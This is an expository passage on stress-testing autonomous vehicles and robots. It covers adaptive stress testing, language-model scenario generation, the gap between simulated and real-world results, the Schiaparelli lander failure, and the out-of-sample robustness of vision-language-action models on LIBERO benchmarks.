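*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The search controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed.

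They compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances directly. Both found collisions in all three scenarios:

| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep reinforcement learning | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian near the kerb | 491 million | 800,000 | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian two metres further back | 1.85 million | 800,000 | Car |
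| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | Pedestrian |

Koren and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search. This is true of the first and third scenarios, but in the second it needed 43% as many. They also multiplied the tree search's average by 100 to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search in the second scenario found a collision in about 18,500 steps on average, far fewer than the neural network needed. But the neural network found likelier collisions in every scenario, by the study's scoring, partly because the tree search could only pick seeds and so could not bring the unnecessary measurement errors down to zero.

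That score, however, gives each step a penalty of ln(1 + M), which is not a true log-likelihood. M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance is from the mean and works for several quantities at once. One 4σ error gets a penalty of ln 5, or about 1.6, while three 2σ errors get 3 ln 3, or about 3.3. The search would therefore favor the single large error, although the three moderate ones are more likely under the study's own Gaussian model. As a result, the crashes it reports as most likely may not be the most likely ones under that model.

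The second scenario revealed a real defect. The car ignored everyone who was not yet in the road, so a pedestrian walking at a steady pace could step in front of it when it was too close to stop. The researchers suggest making the car look beyond the kerb. They had deliberately used a simple, unsafe driving model, so the result shows that the search can find such a defect but is not evidence about the cars that companies were building.

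### Unavoidable crashes and repeated discoveries

In the other two crosswalk scenarios, the pedestrian walked into the car's path in a way that gave engineers nothing to fix. Adaptive stress testing often finds such failures. It also often keeps finding versions of a failure it has already found. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tried to correct both problems by changing the reward.

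To deal with unavoidable crashes, the study used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that specifies a safe distance and a proper response when road users get closer than that. For a car travelling at 11.1 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, the study's settings give a safe distance of about 9 metres, assuming that the car responds instantly, as the simulated one did. A response time of half a second would raise the distance to about 15.5 metres, so the choice of settings affects which failures the search finds.

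The new reward counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen share of the run. The car was not at fault in the most common type of collision found without this change. With the new reward, it behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one collision, errors in the sensor data led the car to keep driving when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

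For the repetition, Corso and colleagues gave the search extra reward for failures that differed from earlier ones. They divided each path into the same number of segments and averaged the distances between the centres of matching segments. They tried this with two cars and two pedestrians:

| Failure | Original reward | Reward for dissimilar failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
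| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the original reward, every failure involved a pedestrian moving towards a car that had already stopped. With the new reward, the search also found two other types of failure, but pedestrians still caused 60% of the failures. Different paths can also expose the same defect, so the measure may reward variety that doesn't help engineers. The researchers tested the two repairs separately and left combining them to future work.

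Zeng and colleagues rule out unavoidable crashes differently, by requiring every scenario to include an escape. A language model turns a written description, such as a car cutting in, into a formal specification, and another program checks it and returns any errors for repair. A solver then makes the smallest changes to simulated traffic that satisfy the specification. It first plans the dangerous manoeuvre against a tested car that does not react. Then it keeps that manoeuvre fixed and searches for a legitimate response, which in one example was braking at 2.8 m/s². If the solver moved both cars at once, it could keep the tested car safe by moving the other car away, which would remove the danger.

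The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation. Its rate of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher than that of a more conventional method tuned separately for each type.

### Constrained sampling and language models in 2026

Testers can also find more failures without an adaptive search by narrowing the range of random choices. In Scenic, a language for describing test scenes, they specify probability distributions for the positions of cars and people, then add constraints, such as requiring another car to be within 15 metres. In *VAST*, Ito and Azumi (2026) used Scenic to test the open-source driving software Autoware at an intersection with blind corners. They first placed another car anywhere on the approach road and released it after a random delay. They then placed it near the intersection and released it only when the tested car approached.

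In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) began with the code of the planner in Baidu's Apollo driving software. They extracted 80 possible transitions between situations, such as from following a lane to making an emergency stop. Their simulator could reproduce some of these transitions, and they combined those with different behaviours of other vehicles, then repeatedly altered the most promising scenarios.

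Language models can write the scenarios too. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, had one model choose positions and speeds for the cars around the tested vehicle. A second, more capable model watched the results and suggested a new approach whenever progress stalled. All three studies published their yields:

| Study | Tests | What counted | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ito and Azumi | 25 with constraints, 25 without | Two road users coming too close in time, with or without a crash | 80% with constraints, 40% without |
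| Kim and colleagues | 20,635 | A collision, a car that stops moving, or an unfinished trip | 2.5% (520 tests) |
| Ghazal and colleagues | Up to 450 in each of ten runs per set-up | A collision | 90.79% |

These percentages can't be compared because each study counted something different and tested different software. Kim and colleagues had the lowest yield but probably the most useful results. They grouped their 520 hazardous behaviours into 156 distinct cases and traced these to 15 root causes. They wrote repairs for four of the causes, which removed the problems without apparent side effects. Their tests covered only 63% of the decision outcomes in the planner's code, so the untested outcomes could involve other faults.

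Ito and Azumi's constraints doubled the number of scenarios found from 10 to 20 and cut the average time to find each one from 259.7 to 110.4 seconds, but they also reduced the variety. In all 20 scenarios found with constraints, two vehicles passed through the same point less than two seconds apart. Of the 10 found without constraints, four were of this type, four had the vehicles on course to collide within three seconds, and two met both conditions.

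The collisions in *Teach-to-Crash* have a similar weakness. By the researchers' rough test, the car could have avoided about 60% of them. The test counts a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least five metres of space to one side or enough room ahead to stop. The avoidable share depends heavily on the set-up: it was 39.80% with one policy for the car's speed and 80.27% with the other. PAFOT, an older method without language models, had a lower share of runs that ended in a collision (79.09%) but found more collisions per simulated hour (179 against 136), so the share of runs that end in a collision is not always the best measure of a search.

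Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, ran language models on a laptop to design rooms for a simulated robot, which had to visit numbered tiles without hitting obstacles. One model wrote the scenarios and another criticised them. The researchers ran 512 of these scenarios 50 times each, and did the same with randomly generated ones. The robot completed fewer runs and hit more obstacles in the rooms the language models designed than in the random ones.

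Part of the reason is that the models usually generated rooms with the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random generator used the whole range. A random generator set to the same maximum would have been a fairer comparison. The models also covered fewer obstacle layouts, and some of their scenarios exceeded the ten-obstacle limit. A failure in such a room is not a corner case, because the input is invalid. Hodge and colleagues recommend an ordinary software check to catch these errors, and suggest using the language models alongside random generation, which covers more of the possible rooms.

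Other researchers use language models to generate scenarios from reports of real accidents. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes how to turn each crash report into a family of related scenarios, so that testers can vary the circumstances of the original crash.

### Generated worlds

Most of these methods set the paths of road users, but the simulation must also produce the data that the car's cameras and lidar would record. A world model is a neural network that generates this data as the vehicle moves. It can be part of a closed-loop test, in which the driving software reacts to the generated scene and its reaction affects the next scene.

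Waymo (2026) built its world model by adapting Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather or the time of day with a written instruction, move other road users, or replay a real trip with the car making a different decision. They can also turn ordinary dashcam videos into simulations. Waymo's example simulations include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a *T. rex*. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported the announcement on February 6.

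Other companies have similar systems. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026) connect a real-time world model to one of NVIDIA's driving models. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a model that generates seven camera views for up to 45 seconds and feeds them to Xiaomi's driving software.

A world model can generate camera images of scenes that a fleet has never recorded, which none of the earlier methods can do. But it doesn't determine which scenes are worth testing or how likely they are, so testers still need a search or a probability model. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) shows how to combine generation with search, although it generates paths instead of images. Its model steers one car in a simulator to create difficult situations for the planner under test, which reacts as the scene unfolds.

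Waymo gave no figures for how many failures its world model had helped find. Engineers have to check that each failure comes from the driving software, not from a flaw in the generated images. Failures in simulators often do not recur on the real system, according to *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026).

One of Waymo's examples was a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. A generated flood could have revealed the defect behind Waymo's later flood recall only if someone had chosen a fast road and deep water, and used an oracle that required the car to stop.

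## How physical and algorithmic stress tests differ

To find out whether a driverless car stops at deep water, engineers can flood a dip in a test road or generate the flood in a simulator. The test road has real water with real reflections, but a crew has to change the depth by hand. The simulator can produce a thousand floods overnight, but they are only as realistic as its model of water. The two kinds of test differ in several other ways:

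| | Physical stress test | Algorithmic stress test |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester changes | Temperature, vibration, water, light or objects around the machine | Messages, sensor data or a simulated scenario |
| What can break | Any part that is present, including the software | Mostly the software |
| Repeatability | Rough, even with good equipment | Close, but not always exact |
| Cost of one more test | Staff time, and sometimes a damaged machine | Usually a little computing time |
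| Danger to people | Real, so testers use dummies, cages and low speeds | None in a simulator, some if the altered data reaches a moving machine |
| What it misses | Situations too rare, costly or dangerous to stage | Anything that nobody modelled |

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues simulated 1,294 encounters between a car and a pedestrian, then staged seven of them on a test track in California. On the track, about eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for around 25 runs, or roughly two and a half hours of staff time per run.

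In five track runs of one test case, the car's closest distance to the pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Repeated simulations of the same case also varied, but less. The simulator was deterministic, so their variation must have come from the driving software or its connection to the simulator. A single pass is therefore weak evidence both on the track and in simulation.

The most important difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that physical tests can reveal effects nobody expected, whereas simulations are better at revealing unexpected combinations of known effects. When a delivery robot is tested in a cold chamber, the grease in its gearbox thickens even if nobody thought of it, but in a simulator this happens only if a programmer has included it. A simulator can add a bus to the robot's route, but the robot in the chamber drives on rollers with no traffic, so a planner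 that would pull out in front of a bus can pass the physical test.

A test track still only approximates a real road. The pedestrian in the California tests was a dummy on a motorised platform, and rain from sprinklers differs from natural rain. As with HALT, engineers have to ask whether a failure on the track could also happen in use.

### Flights computed to strain a real drone

Some tests are hard to classify as physical or algorithmic. *Feasible and Stressful Trajectory Generation for Mobile Robots* (Hildebrandt, Elbaum and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that finds routes a drone can physically fly but has trouble following. The weather is ordinary and all the data is valid, but the route strains the motors and the control software.

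The program scatters 250 points in a cube 30 metres wide. It uses a mathematical model of the drone's motion to calculate which points the drone can reach next from its current position and speed, and discards the others. It then scores each partial route by how far the drone is predicted to stray, extends the five highest-scoring routes, and repeats the process until it has complete routes of ten points.

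Without the model of motion, most routes would be impossible for any drone to fly, so a failure would reveal nothing. In two hours, the full method found 85 valid eight-point routes, while a version without the model found none.

The researchers trained the scoring method on simulated flights of a small commercial drone, the Parrot Anafi, then flew the resulting routes in an outdoor cage. The real drone strayed from the straight lines between points by 4.5 metres on average and by 6.2 metres at most. About 70% of these routes took it more than 4 metres off course, compared with 30% of valid routes chosen without scoring. The manufacturer's control software is not public, so the drone may not have been designed to fly in straight lines, but an operator who expected it to could fly it into a wall.

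The simulation correctly predicted that the scored routes would be harder, but it underestimated how high the drone would climb on one route. That route had a point at 29.9 metres. The simulated drone climbed to 29.9 metres, while the real one reached about 31.3. With a rule to stay below 30 metres, the drone would have passed in simulation but failed outdoors.

### Inputs that break a controller's assumptions

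Control engineers, who design the software that turns a desired height or speed into motor commands, usually simplify the physics. They often assume the machine is linear, meaning that twice the command produces twice the response. This lets them prove that a drone will fly stably, but the proof may not hold once a motor saturates, which happens when it reaches full power and can't respond any further.

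In *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2023) define a stress test as one that breaks such an assumption. They describe each test by the shape, size and speed of the commanded movement, then vary the size and speed. Across tests of a drone, an electric motor and an aircraft, the share of time in saturation ranged from 0% to 95%.

For example, a tester might command a drone to rise and fall smoothly, one metre above and below its hovering height, once every four seconds. With an amplitude A of one metre and a period T of four seconds, the greatest acceleration it needs is

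A(2π/T)² ≈ 2.5 m/s²

Halving the period to two seconds quadruples the peak acceleration to about 9.9 m/s². An ordinary drone's propellers only push upwards, so it can't accelerate downwards faster than gravity, about 9.8 m/s². It will miss the commanded path however good its software is.

Breaking an assumption does not always cause a failure, since many machines cope with brief saturation. Engineers can use the method to find where the mathematical proof stops applying and concentrate their testing there. These tests are algorithmic by the definitions used so far, because the tester changes only the commands, but they expose a physical limit. That limit would never appear in a simulator that leaves out the motors' maximum power.

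### The lander that calculated a negative altitude

On October 19, 2016, the European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on Mars after the lander's software mishandled a genuine sensor reading. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of ESA's inquiry.

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and made the lander swing back and forth about 2.5 times a second. The lander briefly rotated faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor correctly flagged this. While the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest rate the sensor could measure.

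The project team expected the flag to stay up for 15 milliseconds, but it stayed up much longer. If the sensor's limit were 180 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds would add less than three degrees to the estimated angle, while 0.9 seconds would add more than 160. The software's final estimate was off by about 165 degrees, as though the lander were almost upside down.

The lander's radar then measured the distance to the ground, and the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt to get the altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a radar distance of 4 kilometres would become an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres. The software detected a disagreement between the radar and rotation data, but after five seconds it used the radar data anyway because landing was impossible without it. It did not check whether the estimated tilt was wrong.

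Because its altitude estimate was negative, the software released the parachute. It then fired the thrusters for three seconds and shut them off at a height of about 3.7 kilometres. The lander hit the ground 34 seconds later at about 150 metres per second (540 km/h).

The sensor and the software would each have passed a narrow test. In tests after the crash, the sensor worked normally under high acceleration, and the inquiry found that the software had behaved as expected. The failure came from how they worked together, and ESA's tests had missed it for several reasons:

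- The only tool for checking the whole descent was a simulator, and its parachute model left out the pulsing of the canopy. According to the inquiry, this pulsing could by itself explain the fast rotation.
- A laboratory test bench included a version of the sensor, but engineers could use it only to check electrical connections and the signs of its signals. They had no way to make it register motion in a simulated descent.
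- ESA had cancelled a drop test from high altitude. The inquiry concluded that this test would not have revealed the problem, because it would have been slower than sound and the violent parachute motion becomes severe only at higher speeds.

Either of two much cheaper tests could have exposed a weakness before launch. In a physical test, engineers could have spun the sensor past its limit on a turntable and timed how long the flag stayed on, which nobody did after the sensor was delivered. In an algorithmic test, they could have fed the software a negative altitude, much as Ballista's testers fed awkward values to operating systems.

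The inquiry also noted that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and nobody would have found the other weaknesses.

### How often simulated results hold on a track

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated and a real environment in the machine's motion, sensing, actuation and system design. Despite this gap, transfer from simulation played a key role in training drones that beat human champions at racing, according to the survey. But a tester still needs to know how often a simulated pass or failure will also occur in reality.

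Fremont and colleagues tested a Lincoln car running Baidu's Apollo software. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. A test counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe.

For the track, the researchers chose two unsafe cases, three safe cases that lay close to unsafe ones, and two that were safe by a wide margin:

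| Result in simulation | Test cases | Track runs | Track runs with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

One of the five unsafe runs ended in a collision with the dummy, after the software failed to detect it for at least a second. The researchers blamed four of the six unsafe track runs overall on the planner, which kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking.

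The study shows that a simulator can find real failures, but the percentages are imprecise. If the eight runs of unsafe cases were independent, five out of eight would be compatible with a true share between about 24% and 91%. The runs repeated only two cases, so the uncertainty is even greater.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared many more situations using a car one-sixteenth of full size and a simulated copy. Three neural networks had to keep the car in its lane while the researchers distorted its camera images with effects such as blur, noise and artificial fog. They also tried adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to mislead the network:

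| Type of image | Configurations | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted | 285 | 165 (58%) | 44 (15%) | 76 (27%) |
| Adversarial | 36 | 20 (56%) | 16 (44%) | 0 |

The simulator therefore understated the effect of distorted images and overstated the effect of adversarial ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that adversarial changes work better on clean simulated images than on noisy real ones.

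The simulator accounts for only part of the disagreement. The researchers trained each type of network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so the two cars ran different networks. Each configuration also drove only one lap per environment, and some laps might have ended differently on a second attempt.

### False alarms

A false alarm is a failure in simulation that would not happen on the real machine. Engineers may spend weeks tracing it and repairing software that was working, and the repair can also do harm. For example, if a simulator draws shadows so badly that the perception software classifies them as pedestrians, engineers might make the car more cautious about shadows, and it would then brake needlessly on real roads.

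Programs that search for failures may make false alarms more common, because they cannot distinguish a weakness in the driving software from a flaw in the simulator and will exploit either.

A false alarm is at least easy to investigate, because engineers know which scenario to repeat. But one safe run doesn't prove that the alarm was false. Fremont and colleagues ran their two unsafe cases on a track eight times in total. Three runs were safe, but both cases also produced unsafe runs, so an engineer who had tried each case only once might have dismissed a real danger.

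### False passes

A false pass is a test that the machine passes in simulation but would fail in reality. It is more dangerous than a false alarm because engineers rarely have a reason to repeat a test that the machine passed.

False passes can also outnumber the failures found in simulation, even if each pass is fairly reliable. About 1,268 of the California simulations were safe. If one in 15 of those cases would be unsafe on the track, there would be about 85 false passes, compared with about 26 unsafe cases found in simulation. The true number of false passes is probably lower, because ten of the 15 track runs came from cases chosen for being close to unsafe ones.

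Sometimes the machine passes by exploiting the simulator. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) notes that navigation software can learn to take shortcuts through simulated space that a real robot couldn't cross. The oracle, or rule for success, may also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that inserts a part to the right depth, which the simulator counts as a success even though the part wouldn't stay in place. A more realistic simulation wouldn't help if the rule stayed the same, so engineers have to compare the rule with physical results.

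Engineers can't repeat every simulated pass on a real machine, but they can choose which ones to repeat. Stocco and colleagues tried this with 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 of which had failed on the real car. They ran each image through the steering network repeatedly, switching off random parts of the network each time. If the steering decisions varied widely, they treated the network as uncertain.

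Repeating only the 42 passes with the highest uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 failures, compared with about 12 for a random choice of 42. The study reports that the method missed "just 5%" of the cases in which the car left the track for good, but it missed four of the 21 such cases, or 19%. The 5% figure comes from dividing by all 86 passes. The reported saving of about 13 hours also seems too high, since skipping 44 five-minute tests saves less than four hours.

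### What real hardware can correct

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real components, such as a robot's computer or motors, to a simulation of everything else. Engineers don't have to model the delays and limits of the real components, because those are already present in the test. The delivery robot could drive across an empty floor while a simulator supplies the cyclist, and nobody would get hurt if the robot failed to stop.

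Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared four ways of testing a small car. They ran it entirely in simulation, then drove the real car while its software received simulated sensor data. Next they added virtual obstacles to the car's real sensor data, which they call mixed reality. Finally, they used real obstacles. The car failed if it hit an obstacle or left its lane:

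| Driving system and course | Failures in simulation | Real car, simulated view | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar-based, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera-based, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first row is a clear false alarm, and the other two are false passes. Using the real car corrected errors in how the simulated one moved. In left turns, for example, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres, and the simulated car's was 0.81 metres smaller. But it did not remove the false alarm, because the camera-based system still received simulated images. The system probably failed because it had been trained only on real ones.

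The researchers confirmed that perception caused the lidar-based system's failures. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs. With a simulated view, the real car failed twice on this course, but in different places from the fully real test. Similar failure counts are therefore not enough to show that a test is realistic.

Mixed reality matched the real results best, although the study used one small car indoors and few runs. Mixed reality lacks some of the simulator's advantages, because the car has to drive every test in real time and needs a safe space. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* describes a common compromise, in which developers use simulation while building a robot and real-world tests to validate it.

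### What calibration can correct

Engineers can also narrow the gap by calibrating the simulator, which means adjusting its settings until it reproduces measurements from the real machine. Fremont and colleagues took the pedestrian's actual timing from recordings of four track runs and used it to simulate each run five more times. This removed errors caused by imprecise track equipment, such as the platform that a person started by hand when a countdown ended.

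The simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, measured by the worst mismatch in position or timing, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model the slight uphill slope. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

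Calibration in one condition may not carry over to another. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that their simulated car was much more accurate in right turns than in left turns, and they suspect that its developers had calibrated it on right turns.

MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, calibrates the simulated scene instead of the machine. The method takes the log of a real drone flight and searches for obstacle sizes and positions that make a simulated drone follow the same path. It then moves, resizes and rotates the obstacles to create harder versions of the flight, which keeps the tests close to a real event. But a matching path does not prove that the simulation is right, because a misplaced obstacle could compensate for an error in the simulated drone's motion.

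Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, adapted the method to ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot. They started from hand-made layouts, such as narrow corridors and doorways, and left reconstructing real runs to future work. In the resulting simulated tests, one experimental navigation algorithm completed 40.3% of its missions and a newer one completed 71.2%. The search had chosen the test layouts because they were hard for the first algorithm, so the comparison favours the second. Engineers at ANYbotics, the robot's maker, said the tests were useful and exposed weaknesses that manual testing had missed.

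Calibration can't add an effect that is missing from the model. No choice of settings would have made Schiaparelli's simulated parachute pulse, because the model had no equations for pulsing. The inquiry recommended improving the model and designing the landing software to cope with any motion of the lander while the parachute opens. A safe landing would then depend less on how well engineers had predicted the parachute's behaviour.

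## Out-of-sample tests

An out-of-sample test uses only cases that the machine's developers have not already used for training, tuning or repairs. If they have used a case before, testing the machine on it again shows little about how the machine will handle new situations, even if the test is realistic.

A test's harshness does not determine whether it is out-of-sample. If the delivery robot's developers train its software on recordings of a violent storm and then replay that storm as a test, the test is harsh but in-sample. A test on a dry, quiet street in a city where they have never recorded is mild but out-of-sample. The robot might pass the storm test and then misjudge a kerb on the quiet street because the kerbs there are yellow.

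The same test can be out-of-sample for one system and nearly in-sample for another. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) showed this with SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real robot arms. Developers usually train on recordings of real arms, so a high score suggests that a system can cope with unfamiliar images. X-VLA, a broadly trained model with 900 million parameters, succeeded in 92 of 96 trials. The researchers then trained a much smaller model for each task, using 120 demonstrations they recorded in the simulator, close to the test conditions. These models succeeded in 91 of 96 trials. A score on this test therefore means little unless the developers also state what they trained on.

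### Four grades of novelty

Out-of-sample cases differ in how far they lie from the sample:

| Grade | Example for the delivery robot | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| New draws from the same distribution | Another dry crossing at noon on a familiar street | The software has not merely memorised its recordings |
| Altered inputs | A familiar crossing with artificial blur added to the video | The software tolerates that amount of blur |
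| New places or combinations | A street in a new city, or fog and a swerving cyclist together | Its skills carry over to that place or combination |
| Kinds of event nobody listed | A runaway parade balloon, if no developer had thought of one | It coped with that one event |

The grades do not rank cases by difficulty, because heavy blur on a familiar street can be harder than clear weather in a new city.

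Testers can't write a test for an event that nobody has thought of, because writing the test requires thinking of the event. They can record ordinary operation and look afterwards for anything the developers had not foreseen, or ask outsiders to invent cases. Even then, handling one surprise, such as a parade balloon, is weak evidence that a machine will handle the next, which may have nothing in common with it. How often a fleet will meet such surprises is a separate statistical question.

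### Underspecification

Machine-learning developers routinely set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest and measure performance on the held-out part. This tests the model on new draws from the same distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explained in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* why such a test can leave important behaviour undetermined.

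Training searches for a predictor f with a low average error,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where X is an input, Y is the correct answer, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and the average runs over the distribution of the training data. Often many different predictors achieve almost the same low error. The training procedure is then underspecified, much like a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. It returns one of the many solutions, and arbitrary details such as the random starting values determine which one.

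D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about half a point apart on the ordinary photographs and 11 points apart on the pixelated ones. The ordinary scores did not reliably predict which copies would do better under stress.

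A larger classifier averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, but its copies still varied much more under stress than on ordinary photographs. Both classifiers are old, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their age.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from misleading training data. If every pedestrian in the robot's recordings wore a coat, every copy of the software trained on them might learn to look for coats and fail in summer. With underspecification, one copy may detect pedestrians in summer clothes while another, trained on the same recordings, does not. Engineers who stress test one copy and then retrain the software therefore have to repeat the test, even if the data and code have not changed.

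### Moving the soup

Much of the recent evidence about robots comes from vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. The best models succeed more than 97% of the time.

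The standard test is barely out-of-sample. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) examined ten tasks in which a robot arm has to pick up a named object. In six of them, the object is in exactly the same place in all 50 test cases. In the other four, its position varies by at most 1.9 centimetres.

The researchers moved the object by 4 to 12 centimetres. They kept only the placements where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time, which is good evidence that the tasks were still possible. X-VLA's success rate fell from 97.8% to 22.1%, while another model's, π0.5's, fell only from 98.2% to 89.5%. Ide and colleagues call this underspecification, which uses the term loosely because the two models differ in design and training, unlike the 50 copies of the classifier. But a buyer who compared only the standard scores would have had no reason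 to prefer either model.

The result also depends on how many movements the model carries out before using a new camera image. π0.5 scored 89.5% with ten movements and 40.2% with its default of 50. The system under test therefore has to include such settings as well as the trained network.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered the LIBERO tasks in seven ways to make 10,030 new ones. The table compares two of the models they tested with figures for π0.5 from *CogACT2* (2026). All are success rates:

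| Change | π0, 2025 | OpenVLA-OFT, 2025 | π0.5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 13.8% | 56.4% | 78.4% |
| Arm starts in another pose | 6.0% | 31.9% | 73.6% |
| Instruction reworded | 58.8% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Different lighting | 85.0% | 88.7% | 96.2% |
| Different background | 81.4% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 75.8% | 89.0% |
| Objects added or moved | 68.9% | 74.2% | 84.5% |
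| All tasks | 53.6% | 69.6% | 84.4% |

The models performed fairly well under new lighting and backgrounds, which leave the correct movements unchanged. In 2025 they performed much worse from new starting poses, which require different movements. π0.5 has closed most of that gap. Another method, from *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026), reached 85.15% on the full set but succeeded in only 49 of 80 trials on real robots, although those trials involved other tasks.

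Combined changes to test conditions reduce success more than their separate effects suggest. If two changes each left 80% of successes intact and acted independently, 64% should survive both. When Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, success was consistently lower than this kind of multiplication predicts. A machine that passes separate tests in fog and in glare may therefore do worse in both together than engineers would calculate from the separate results.

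The strength of each disturbance also matters. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models 93,800 times with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 39.7–62.7%. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur but only 2.2% under strong blur. TBD-VLA kept about 68% at every strength, so a test with only mild blur would have made the two models look similar.

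### Does a good score mean the robot can handle new tasks?

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued in *LIBERO-PRO* that models were replaying memorised movements. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. The arm also carried out the usual task when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

Ide and colleagues found better behaviour in ten tasks that share one scene. When they gave the models the instruction for a different task, the models completed the requested task in 76% to 99% of runs and never completed the original one. The two findings are compatible, because a model can succeed without using the instruction if a scene always goes with the same task, but not if ten tasks share the scene.

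Average scores can mislead when a system does well on some tests and badly on others. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that π0.5 averages 53.3% across four kinds of change in LIBERO-PRO, against 62.1% for a newer system. But π0.5's four scores are 96.0%, 95.8%, 20.8% and 0.75%, while the newer system's all lie between 57% and 74%. A warehouse where objects never move might do better with π0.5.

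In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) tested how well a program could perform by copying alone. The program stores about 137,000 moments from recorded demonstrations, finds the 13 that best match the current situation and blends the movements that followed them. With no trained control policy, it succeeded in 91.7% of standard LIBERO runs and 82.4% of runs on 420 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus. On the altered tasks, it beat seven of nine trained models. The margin of error with 420 runs is almost four percentage points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

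A high score on LIBERO-Plus is weak evidence that a robot can do something that wasn't in its demonstrations, because many of the altered tasks need nearly the same movements as the originals. This similarity doesn't prove that the trained models only copy.

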